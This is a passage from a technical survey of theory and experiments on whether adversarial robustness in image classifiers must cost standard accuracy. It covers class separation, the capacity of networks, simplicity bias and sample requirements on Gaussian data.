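The first term is small when the classifier is right about the unperturbed input. The second term, which does not contain the label y, is large when some allowed x′ gets a score of the opposite sign to x, so minimizing it pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The number λ balances the two terms, and small values favour robustness. On the alternating line, the solution approaches the Bayes classifier as λ grows and the constant classifier as λ shrinks to zero.

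TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where earlier defences had reached at most about 47%. It also won a 2018 competition with roughly 2,000 submissions. The identity behind the method also holds for distributions in which accuracy and robustness do not conflict, so this success is not evidence that photographs resemble the line with alternating labels.

### The argument from human vision

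The Bayes classifier on the alternating line labels every point correctly, including perturbed ones. If the adversary moves x from 0.19 to 0.21, the correct label changes from +1 to −1, and so does the classifier's prediction. This still counts as a robust error because the prediction is compared with the label of the original input. The example therefore shows a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness only if allowed perturbations cross true class boundaries.

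Perturbations too small for people to see should not do this, so Raghunathan and colleagues point to human vision as a robust and accurate classifier. For the same reason, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, rejects the idea that no robust classifier exists. People who cannot see a change have a boundary error of zero, so by the identity above their robust error equals their standard error. If that error is low, the accuracy lost in adversarial training must have another cause. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss to limited data, whereas Nakkiran proposes that the functions available to training may be too simple.

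How much this proves depends on how accurate people are, and Tsipras and colleagues replied that the best models are more accurate than people on some benchmarks. Suppose people misclassified 5% of the images in a benchmark and the best network misclassified 1%. Human vision would then show only that a robust error of 5% is possible. An unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy could still account for up to four percentage points of lost accuracy.

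Tsipras and colleagues also reply that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may still get their accuracy from non-robust features, and lose it when robust training makes those features unusable. This could well be true, but the loss would then come from how networks learn, so it would no longer be inevitable.

### Measured distances between image classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images with different labels lie in four datasets. If two such images are more than 2ε apart, the adversary cannot turn both into the same image, so a classifier can correctly classify every allowed version of both. For each training and test image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label.

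| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε once a few bad examples are removed. In SVHN, these were three of the 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with contradictory labels and one very noisy image. In Restricted ImageNet, they were three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

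Yang and colleagues then proved that separated classes allow a perfect classifier. Suppose that any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i) / r

and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest value. For an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each distance by less than r, and so each value by less than 1. The value for the correct class stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the answer does not change. Both the standard and the robust error are zero.

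The functions fᵢ are locally Lipschitz, meaning that near the data their values change by at most a fixed multiple (here 1/r) of the change in the input. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and blamed training methods that either fail to produce locally Lipschitz functions or generalize badly.

### Smoothness and generalization in trained networks

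To test this diagnosis, they measured how steeply each network's output changes near the test images. A search similar to PGD looked for the largest change in output relative to the change in input, and they averaged the results. On CIFAR-10 they found:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74% | 21.32% | 28.5 |
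| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.1 |

The robust networks are much smoother, but smoothness does not guarantee standard or robust accuracy. Gradient regularization, which penalizes steep slopes directly, made the network almost as smooth as adversarial training did, but the network had half the robust accuracy and lower standard accuracy.

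The robust networks also generalized worse. The adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of the unperturbed training images correctly, 16 points above its accuracy on test images. Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of adversarial training from 91.68% to 93.05% and its robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. The difference between training and test accuracy fell from 5.1 points to about zero.

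The difference shrank mainly because accuracy on the training images fell, from 96.8% to 92.9%, so the smaller difference is weaker support for their diagnosis than it looks. A normally trained network with dropout had a standard accuracy of 96.66%, 3.6 points higher than the adversarially trained one. Dropout removed the overfitting to unperturbed images, but most of the lost accuracy was not recovered. A method that minimizes a mixture of ordinary and robust loss came closer to normal training, with 95.19% standard and 55.22% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with dropout reached 85.20%, compared with 93.87% for standard training with dropout.

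*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize. It mostly uses networks whose outputs never change by more than their inputs do, which makes it easy to calculate a guaranteed minimum for their robust accuracy.

### Separated samples and separated distributions

The proof by Yang and colleagues concerns all images that could occur, while their measurements cover a finite collection. They acknowledge this gap but argue that close pairs must be rare if the test sets contain none, so high accuracy and robustness should at least be possible on those test sets.

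However, separation in the ℓ∞ distance is very easy to achieve. Two CIFAR-10 images are close only if all 3,072 colour values nearly agree, which almost never happens with two independent photographs, even of the same class. Images of random noise would be separated too. Each colour value has a 12% chance of falling within 2ε of its counterpart in another noise image, so the chance that all of them do is below 1 in 10^2,800. If the noise images were labelled at random, the classes would look separated, but no classifier could do better than guessing on new images.

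The test would also miss the conflict in the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Yang and colleagues point out that this distribution is not separated, because its normally distributed features can take any value and its robust feature is sometimes wrong. But a sample would not reveal this, because among 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, the closest two with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, while 2ε is 0.12.

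More elaborate calculations on finite datasets have the same limitation. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) showed how to compute the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on a given set of images from two classes. They pair images that have different labels and lie within 2ε of each other. The adversary can make paired images identical, so every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The lowest possible robust error is the largest number of such pairs, with no image used twice, divided by the number of images. For cats and horses from the CIFAR-10 training set, this minimum error was zero up to an ε of about 0.2, more than six times the usual value.

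*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to more than two classes, where considering pairs of images is no longer enough. If an adversary can make any two of three equally likely images from different classes identical, but not all three, the lowest possible error is 1/2, and reaching it requires some random guessing. If the adversary can make all three identical, the lowest possible error is 2/3. Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fall further short of the optimum with many classes than with two, so the networks could do better on those particular images. On new images the lowest possible error may be higher, as the noise example illustrates.

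### Estimates of the unavoidable robust error

A statement about new images requires an estimate of the distribution, which Zhang and Sun (2024) attempted in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. They reason that a robust classifier must give each image's label to all its neighbours. To represent this, they blur the distribution by spreading each image's probability evenly over its perturbation set. Blurring can make separate classes overlap, and it never lowers the Bayes error, the standard error of the Bayes classifier. On the alternating line, blurring mixes the two labels equally almost everywhere, so the Bayes error rises from 0 to about 1/2, which matches the robust error of the constant classifier.

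A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), describes this forced agreement with neighbours as a source of error in addition to the uncertainty already in the labels.

Zhang and Sun tried the method on Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset with a known formula. With ε = 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The calculated limit on robust accuracy was 85.72%, and a trained network reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10, with small perturbations of 2/255, they calculated a limit of 67.49%. Certified training, which aims for provable robustness rather than robustness only tested with attacks, had reached 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023.

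The CIFAR-10 limit is much less reliable than the one for Moons, because there is no formula for the distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around every known image and adds up the bumps. The estimated overlap between classes therefore depends on the width of the bumps, and tens of thousands of images are very few for a space with 3,072 dimensions.

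An older result suggests that the estimate exaggerates the overlap. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues classified 70.90% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attacks with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5. That adversary is stronger than one limited to ℓ∞ perturbations of size 2/255, whose ℓ2 length is at most 0.44, yet the network's measured accuracy exceeded the supposed limit of 67.49%. The attack may have missed some successful perturbations, but it would have to have missed them on more than 3% of the images for the true accuracy to be below that limit.

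Zhang and Sun also reject the argument from separated classes, because a photograph loses information and a picture that looks like a cat may show the back of a dog. When people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, they did not all choose the same label for more than a third of them. But this uncertainty limits standard accuracy even without an adversary. It causes a conflict with robustness only where a small perturbation changes which label is most probable, and disagreement about unaltered images does not measure whether that happens.

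### How far robustness moves the best boundary

Even where classes do overlap, the most robust classifier may differ very little from the most accurate one. A single coordinate is enough to see why. Let a classifier answer +1 above a threshold t and −1 below it, and let p₊(x) and p₋(x) be the densities of the two classes, weighted by how common each class is. The Bayes classifier puts t where the densities are equal. An adversary who can move x by ε succeeds on every −1 input above t − ε and every +1 input below t + ε. The robust error is therefore lowest where

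p₋(t − ε) = p₊(t + ε)

For smooth densities, the gap between this threshold and the Bayes threshold is roughly proportional to ε. Suppose the classes follow normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, and 80% of inputs have the label −1. The Bayes threshold is 0.693, and with ε = 0.1 the most robust threshold is 0.770. Using the robust threshold instead of the Bayes threshold raises the standard error only from 11.21% to 11.25%.

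Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a general version for two classes and any number of coordinates. They place no restriction on the classifier, which may assign the label +1 to a region of any shape. They compare the +1 region with the lowest robust error to the +1 region of the Bayes classifier, using the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most

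- C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners but is not wilder than that (technically, if it is locally Lipschitz)
- C′ε if the boundary is smooth, in a sense that depends on how the adversary measures distance

where C and C′ do not depend on ε. Examples in the paper indicate that neither power of ε can be improved.

The theorem requires the distribution to stay fixed as ε changes and the densities to be continuous. Their sum must be positive everywhere, and near the Bayes boundary their difference must grow at least in proportion to the distance from it. The alternating line violates these conditions because its labels switch abruptly and its pattern becomes finer as ε shrinks, which leaves no fixed boundary to approach. The separated classes of Yang and colleagues violate the positivity condition, because the density is zero between the classes.

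Limiting how far the boundary moves does not by itself limit the increase in standard error. The extra standard error is the difference between the two densities, integrated over the region where the two classifiers disagree. Near the Bayes boundary this difference is close to zero, so a small shift can add almost no error, as in the example with the two normal distributions. In high dimensions, however, a thin layer around the boundary can contain most of the data, so the extra error may be large even if the boundary has hardly moved.

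High dimension also weakens the distance bound. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this quantity is 0.999, so the bound hardly shrinks with ε. The exponents in the new bounds do not depend on d, but the constants do. For a smooth boundary, C′ grows in proportion to d, so the bound is proportional to dε, which is about 96 for CIFAR-10. Since no two images can be more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ distance, the bound is informative only if the remaining factor, which depends on the unknown densities, is below about 0.01.

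Morris and colleagues prove that the same rates hold with high probability for finite data if the number of training examples is at least of order ε^(−Cd), with C between 3/2 and 3. That is roughly enough examples to fill the input space densely. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, even C = 3/2 gives more than 10^6,900 images. Morris and colleagues suspect that about one example in every ball of radius ε would be enough if the boundary is smooth, but that would still be around 10^4,600 images.

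## Tasks on which simple classifiers cannot be both accurate and robust

If the classes are far enough apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists, but the hypothesis class, the set of functions training can choose from, may not include it. Nakkiran constructed two learning problems in which some complicated classifier is both accurate and robust but no simple classifier is. More training data would not remove this conflict, because the hypothesis class causes it.

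### A majority vote that needs rounding

In the simpler problem, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the input's n coordinates is also +1 or −1 and independently matches the label with probability 0.51. A single coordinate predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but a majority vote over many coordinates is very accurate. This vote is a linear classifier that predicts the sign of x₁ + … + xₙ.

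On average, each coordinate moves the sum by 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 towards the label. (Nakkiran's text has 0.01, which changes only the constants.) With n = 100,000, the sum averages 2,000 in the label's direction and has a standard deviation of about 316. This average is more than six standard deviations from zero, so the vote is wrong for about one input in eight billion.

An adversary with ε = 1/2 can move the sum by 50,000 and reverse practically every vote. Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because most of them cancel. If each coordinate moves by a random amount between −1/2 and 1/2, the sum typically shifts by only about 91. Nakkiran wanted the example to have this property because image networks also tolerate random noise much better than adversarial perturbations.

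Choosing other weights does not help. By the formula for the worst margin, a linear classifier withstands the attack only if y(w·x) is larger than ½‖w‖₁. For this, the coordinates that vote for the correct class must carry more than three quarters of the total weight. On average they carry at most 51% of it, so they can exceed three quarters for at most 0.51/0.75 = 68% of inputs. No linear classifier can therefore have a robust accuracy above 68%, and a vote over more than a few coordinates does far worse:

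| Coordinates in the vote | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 101 | 58.0% | below 0.001% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | practically 0% |

Nakkiran's Theorem 2 turns this pattern into an inequality. It covers only linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, in other words votes over some subset of the coordinates:

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1, where γ = (ε − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49))

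The proof compares two bounds that both shrink exponentially with k, the number of coordinates in the vote. The standard error is at least 0.49^k, the probability that all k coordinates are wrong, and the robust accuracy is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2). Together, these imply that the robust accuracy is at most the standard error raised to a power γ, which is about 0.16 at ε = 1/2. A vote with a standard error of 1% therefore has a robust error of at least 52%. This bound is loose, because a standard error of 1% actually takes about 13,500 coordinates, and a vote over that many has almost no robust accuracy.

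The remedy is to round every coordinate to +1 or −1 before counting the votes. Changes smaller than 1 cannot alter the rounded values, so the robust error equals the standard error, one in eight billion. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked input looks like a member of the wrong class, but here the attack destroys no information. Training fails to use that information only because the classifier must be linear.

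The restriction is also easy to remove, because a neural network with one hidden layer can solve the task robustly. Two ReLU units per coordinate are enough to do the rounding. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative.

### A hard function behind an easy coordinate

Nakkiran acknowledges that a robust classifier that only adds a rounding step may be an unsatisfying example, and therefore built a task in which robustness takes exponentially more computation. Let z be a string of n random bits, and let g be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every such string. The label is y = g(z) and the input is

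x = (ε·g(z), z)

The first coordinate is 0 for one class and ε for the other, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate makes no mistakes on unperturbed data. An adversary can set the coordinate to ε/2 for both classes, and a robust classifier then has to compute g(z) from the remaining coordinates. If ε is below 1/2, rounding recovers their original values, so a classifier that can compute g has a robust error of zero.

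The difficulty depends on g. Nakkiran chooses a function for which any program that does noticeably better than guessing needs a running time exponential in n. Every faster classifier has a robust error of almost 1/2 or more. A randomly chosen function will do, because it generally has no description shorter than a list of its values, which has about 10³⁰ entries for n = 100.

Fast classifiers also face a tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy. If a fast classifier's answer depends on the first coordinate for a share s of the strings, its standard accuracy is at most about 50% + s/2 and its robust accuracy is at most about 50% − s/2. Each point of standard accuracy above 50% therefore requires giving up at least a point of robust accuracy, the same rate as on the line with alternating labels. Here, however, a program with enough running time can avoid the tradeoff, which no classifier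 can do on that line.

The easy coordinate can look like any other. In the formal version of the task, pairs of coordinates encode the bits, and each coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The differences between certain pairs of coordinates encode the label, and a small perturbation can erase this information.

Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests that a function too hard for neural networks of a given size is a more realistic case. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, add that people seem to classify natural inputs both robustly and efficiently. If so, recognizing perturbed photographs does not take exponential time, though it may still take more computation than current networks can perform.

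Degwekar and colleagues also constructed tasks in which a fast robust classifier exists but no fast algorithm can learn it from examples, even though an accurate non-robust classifier is easy to learn. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them. Conversely, they proved that any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield a one-way function. They would be surprised if ordinary image classification did so, so they suggest that efficient methods for learning robust image classifiers may exist but have not yet been found. The converse uses a strict definition of "hard to learn", in which a single fast adversary defeats every learner. It also assumes that a fast robust classifier exists, so it can't rule out that networks of a practical size are too simple to be both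 accurate and robust.

### Fitting the training images robustly

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that image networks lack capacity, because adversarially trained networks fit the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, even under attack. But storing a finite list of answers can be much easier than computing the rule that generates them. In the hidden-function task, a network could store g(z) for a million training strings and answer correctly under every attack on them, yet still have to guess on a new string if the adversary erased the first coordinate.

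Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that deep networks have enough capacity to memorize adversarial examples of training images with random labels, although some adversarial training algorithms failed to converge on them. No classifier could do better than chance on new images labeled this way. A network can therefore be perfectly robust on its training set even when no robust classifier exists for new data.

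Li and colleagues calculated how large a network needs to be to fit a training set robustly. They assume N training points with d coordinates each, two classes at least 2r apart, and a perturbation size below r/2. Under these assumptions, a ReLU network with roughly Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify every training point correctly under every allowed perturbation. For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 150 million. They also proved that fitting some datasets robustly requires at least on the order of √(Nd) parameters.

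The number of parameters needed for robust fitting depends on how large the perturbations are compared with the distance between the classes. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) defines ρ as the perturbation size divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels. When ρ is extremely small, below 1/(5N√d), robustly fitting N points in d dimensions takes about √N parameters, no more than ordinary fitting. For larger ρ the requirement grows, and some datasets need a first layer with at least ρ² times the smaller of N − 1 and d units. With the distances that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, ρ is about 0.29, which gives a minimum of about 260 units. These bounds do not cover accuracy on new inputs, whether perturbed or not.

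### Linearly separable classes that need huge networks

Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever the classes are separated. Li and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a ReLU network needs exponentially many parameters to classify new inputs from such classes accurately, even without an adversary. This result can't explain why standard training does better than adversarial training, since both would fail.

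They therefore also assumed that a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly. A fast algorithm can then reach an error of β on unperturbed data with on the order of d/β² training examples. Their main theorem shows that, for some linearly separable classes at least 2r apart, every ReLU network with fewer than about (1/2r)^((d−1)/6) parameters still has a robust error above a fixed positive constant. This holds when the perturbation size is any fixed fraction of r, however small. The theorem also requires the data distribution to put non-negligible probability on every part of the two classes.

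The construction resembles Nakkiran's hidden-function task. Li and colleagues place a regular grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K ≈ 1/(2r) points along each axis, and label the K^(d−1) grid points arbitrarily. The last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below it for the other. A linear classifier can label unperturbed points from this coordinate alone, but the adversary can set it to exactly 1/2, so a robust classifier has to recover the label from the position in the grid. A network with too few parameters can't represent every possible labelling of so many points. With r = 0.1 and d = 100, the grid has about 10⁶⁹ points, and the lower bound on the number of parameters is on the order of 3 × 10¹¹.

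Like Nakkiran's task, the theorem shows that bad labellings exist, but it gives no reason to think that the labels of photographs are so irregular. Li and colleagues prove that a simple classifier can be accurate on unperturbed data, but they do not prove that adversarial training would lower that accuracy.

Photographs may also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface within the input space, and the adversary must stay on that surface, a network whose size is exponential in roughly k instead of d is enough. Li and colleagues proved a matching worst-case lower bound of about (2r√(d/k))^(−k/2) parameters, but it is weak for realistic values. With d = 200,000 for an ImageNet photograph, k = 40 and r = 0.005, the bound is about 1,000 parameters, far fewer than any image network has.

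### Robust memorization without a loss of accuracy

A network that fits the training set robustly but fails on new perturbed inputs can still have high standard accuracy. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, proved this under three assumptions. The inputs are bounded, the classes are more than twice the perturbation size apart, and a network of moderate size has almost no standard error but is fragile. They combine this fragile network with a memory of the training set:

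- within the perturbation set of a training point, output that point's label
- everywhere else, output the fragile network's answer

The combined classifier has perfect robust accuracy on the training set and almost no standard error, but its robust error on new inputs remains high. It needs only about Nd more parameters than the fragile network. A classifier that is also robust on new inputs can need exponentially many parameters, by an extension of the grid argument.

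Li and Li's result answers the capacity objection, since a network needs little capacity to reach 100% robust training accuracy, even where robustness on new inputs takes much more. But the result also weakens the case that limited capacity causes the loss of standard accuracy. If a network can fully satisfy the adversarial training objective and remain accurate on unperturbed inputs, then lacking the capacity for true robustness does not force it to lose standard accuracy. Limited capacity better explains the large drop in robust accuracy between training and test images.

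Li and Li then asked whether gradient descent would find such a solution. They analysed a two-layer convolutional network on inputs made of patches, where one patch carries a signal for the class and the others contain random noise. The adversary can cancel almost all of the signal but can't perturb the noise in this model. The network first learns part of the signal, then nearly stops learning it and begins to memorize the noise in each training input. At the end of training, the standard test error and the robust training error are both close to zero, but the robust test error is at least about 1/2.

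In this model, the adversary never cancels the signal completely, so a network of the same size that used only the signal would be perfectly robust. The failure therefore comes from training, which reaches a different solution, and not from limited capacity. In a small simulation, the trained network had 98.5% standard accuracy and 17.5% robust accuracy on test data, but the adversary in that simulation could cancel the whole signal, so no classifier could have had more than 50% robust accuracy.

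Very small networks lose standard accuracy under adversarial training because they lack capacity. When Li and Li adversarially trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, the networks predicted the same digit for every image, although standard training made them accurate. Networks at least 12 times the original size reached over 99% robust training accuracy, so this collapse can't explain the loss in large networks that fit their training images robustly.

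### The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit

A different line of theory treats robustness as smoothness, measured by the Lipschitz constant, which is a function's greatest steepness anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with too few parameters can't fit noisy data and also have a small Lipschitz constant. For n training examples with d coordinates and a model with p parameters, the theorem states that with high probability

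if the average squared training error is at most σ² − τ, then the Lipschitz constant is at least about (τ/σ)·√(nd/p)

Here σ² is the average variance of the label for a given input, so the condition means that the model has fitted part of the noise. A smooth fit takes about nd parameters, d times as many as there are training examples. The theorem assumes that σ² is positive, that the parameters are not enormous and that the model's output changes smoothly with them. It also assumes that the inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry is a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which a smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs.

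The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are random coin flips. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L is almost constant on the data, so it fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit. About nd parameters are also enough, because a model can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training point, which requires storing only the points and their labels.

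Bubeck and Sellke compared the theorem with trained networks, in what they call a highly speculative discussion. They guessed that the number of dimensions in which images effectively vary is much smaller than the number of pixels. By this estimate, a robust network for ImageNet would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. ImageNet might therefore have lacked robust models simply because the networks were too small.

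The theorem relates the training error to the Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke call the connection with robust error on new inputs an open problem. The Lipschitz constant is the function's steepest slope over all inputs, so one steep place makes it large. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function is steep only in rare places, and new inputs might seldom fall near them.

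The theorem also does not imply any loss of standard accuracy. A small model could stay smooth by not fitting the noise, and fitting noise does not improve predictions on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and cite early-stopping experiments by Rice and colleagues as support.

The number of parameters required also depends on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a lower bound of order √(n/p) for arbitrary distributions, which does not rule out a smooth fit with about n parameters.

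*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) tries to connect the theory to robust test error. It proves that a smooth function that fits the noise has a higher robust error on new inputs than on the training set. But the same gap exists without an adversary, since no function can predict the noise in new labels. The paper also derives a minimum Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), but this is 1.004 for the dimensions of CIFAR-10, which is hardly a restriction.

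### Capacity that training leaves unused

Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when the network is large enough to represent one. Nakkiran mentions the possibility that gradient descent finds networks that are too simple to be robust. In that case, the relevant set of functions is the one that training reaches, which can be much smaller than the set the architecture can represent.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which each of 50 coordinates alone determines the label. A single threshold separates the classes on one coordinate. On each of the others, the classes alternate across five intervals, so a classifier needs four thresholds. The most robust classifiers combine all the coordinates, so an adversary must change many of them at once.

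The trained networks used only the coordinate with the single threshold. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of the other 49 coordinates among the inputs, the networks' predictions did not change, but when they shuffled the simple coordinate, accuracy fell to chance. With the simple coordinate removed from the data, the same kinds of network learned the others and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity and examples to use the complex features. Adversarial training on the proposed datasets made networks somewhat more robust, but they still ignored every complex feature.

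This preference for the simple coordinate can also lower standard accuracy. In a variant where the simple coordinate allowed only 95% accuracy and each of the others allowed 100%, normally trained networks still relied on the simple one and reached about 95% on test data. This loss occurs under standard training, so it is not an example of adversarial training lowering accuracy.

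## Gaussian data: sample requirements and exact error formulas

When each class follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, theorists can calculate both standard and robust errors exactly. In the simplest cases, a linear classifier is optimal with or without an adversary, so a restricted hypothesis class cannot cause the conflict between standard and robust accuracy. Researchers have used such data to find out how many examples robust learning needs, and how far the most robust classifier's standard accuracy falls below the best possible when data are unlimited.

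### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues studied two equally common classes with

x ~ N(yθ, σ²I)

The learner does not know the vector θ, which has length √d and therefore coordinates of typical size 1. The noise σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). A simple way to learn θ is to average yᵢxᵢ over the n training examples. The learner then uses this average, w, as the weights of a linear classifier.

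Their Theorem 4 shows that a single example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability. For example, with a million coordinates, σ = 16 and every coordinate of θ equal to 1, each coordinate of the one training example is almost pure noise. But w·x adds up a million products, and most of the noise cancels. The sum averages 1,000,000 in the direction of the correct label with a standard deviation of about 257,000, which gives an accuracy of about 99.99%.

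Under attack the noise no longer cancels. The adversary lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, including their noise. After n examples the noise in each weight has standard deviation σ/√n and an average absolute value of about 0.8σ/√n. The attack therefore costs about 0.8εσd/√n, compared with a signal of d, and the learner needs more than about 0.64ε²σ² examples to withstand it. In this example with ε = 0.25, that is about 10:

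| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | below 0.01% |
| 5 | above 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 36% |
| 15 | above 99.99% | 98.7% |
| 20 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

At the highest noise level the theorem allows, σ² is proportional to √d, so the number of examples required is a constant times ε²√d. By Theorem 5, this many examples bring the robust error of the averaging rule down to 1% for ε up to 1/4. If ε is below ¼d^(−1/4), one example is again enough.

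Theorem 6 shows that no other algorithm can do much better. The theorem assumes that θ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and that σ is a constant times d^(1/4). If the number of examples is at most a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is practically the same as guessing. This holds even for nonlinear classifiers and for algorithms with unlimited computing power.

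The proof uses the distribution of θ given the training examples, which is normal and centred on an estimate m. Given the same examples, a new input from the positive class is normally distributed around m, and one from the negative class around −m with the same spread. If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every positive input and add it to every negative one, without knowing which classifier it is attacking. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart.

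The coordinates of m have a standard deviation of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such values is roughly √(2 ln d) times that. Requiring this largest value to stay below ε gives the bound, including its logarithm. The logarithm makes the bound weak at realistic sizes. In the example with a million coordinates, the bound rules out no sample size, because even one training point typically makes the largest coordinate of m exceed 0.25.

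Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, later derived matching upper and lower bounds on the excess robust error for this kind of data. The excess robust error is the difference between a learned classifier's robust error and the lowest possible robust error. The bounds do not assume that θ comes from a normal distribution.

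### Binary features need fewer examples

The extra examples are not always necessary. Schmidt and colleagues also considered inputs whose coordinates are each +1 or −1. Each coordinate has the sign yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ, where θ is an unknown string of signs and τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). This is Nakkiran's majority vote setup, except that the learner has to learn the signs θᵢ.

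One example is again enough for a standard error of 1%, but with τ at its smallest allowed size, an algorithm that outputs a linear classifier needs at least about ε²d/log d examples to do clearly better than guessing under attack. Linear classifiers can withstand an ε of at most about 3τ in this setting, and at that size the requirement is again of order √d, ignoring the logarithmic factor. But if the classifier first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1, one example is enough for a robust error of 1% at any ε below 1.

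MNIST images are almost black and white, so thresholding should help there too. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer and found that the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. The original network could have learned such a layer itself, so the change only narrowed the set of functions the network could learn. On CIFAR-10, where colour values are not close to two extremes, thresholding made no significant difference.

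These theorems are about robust generalization and do not by themselves predict that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. In the table above, standard accuracy is nearly perfect from the first example and never falls as the classifier becomes robust. Schmidt and colleagues found that image networks, too, need more data for robust accuracy than for standard accuracy. The theorems can explain why the CIFAR-10 network described at the start was much less robust on test images than on training images, but not why it also made more mistakes on unperturbed test images.

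### The most robust rule with unlimited data

A loss of standard accuracy does appear in Gaussian data when the coordinates differ in how informative they are. Let the learner know the distribution, with class means μ and −μ, equally common classes and a variance of 1 in every coordinate. Under an ℓ∞ attack, a linear rule with weights w then has

standard accuracy = Φ( w·μ / ‖w‖₂ )

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

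where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first expression is largest when w points in the direction of μ.

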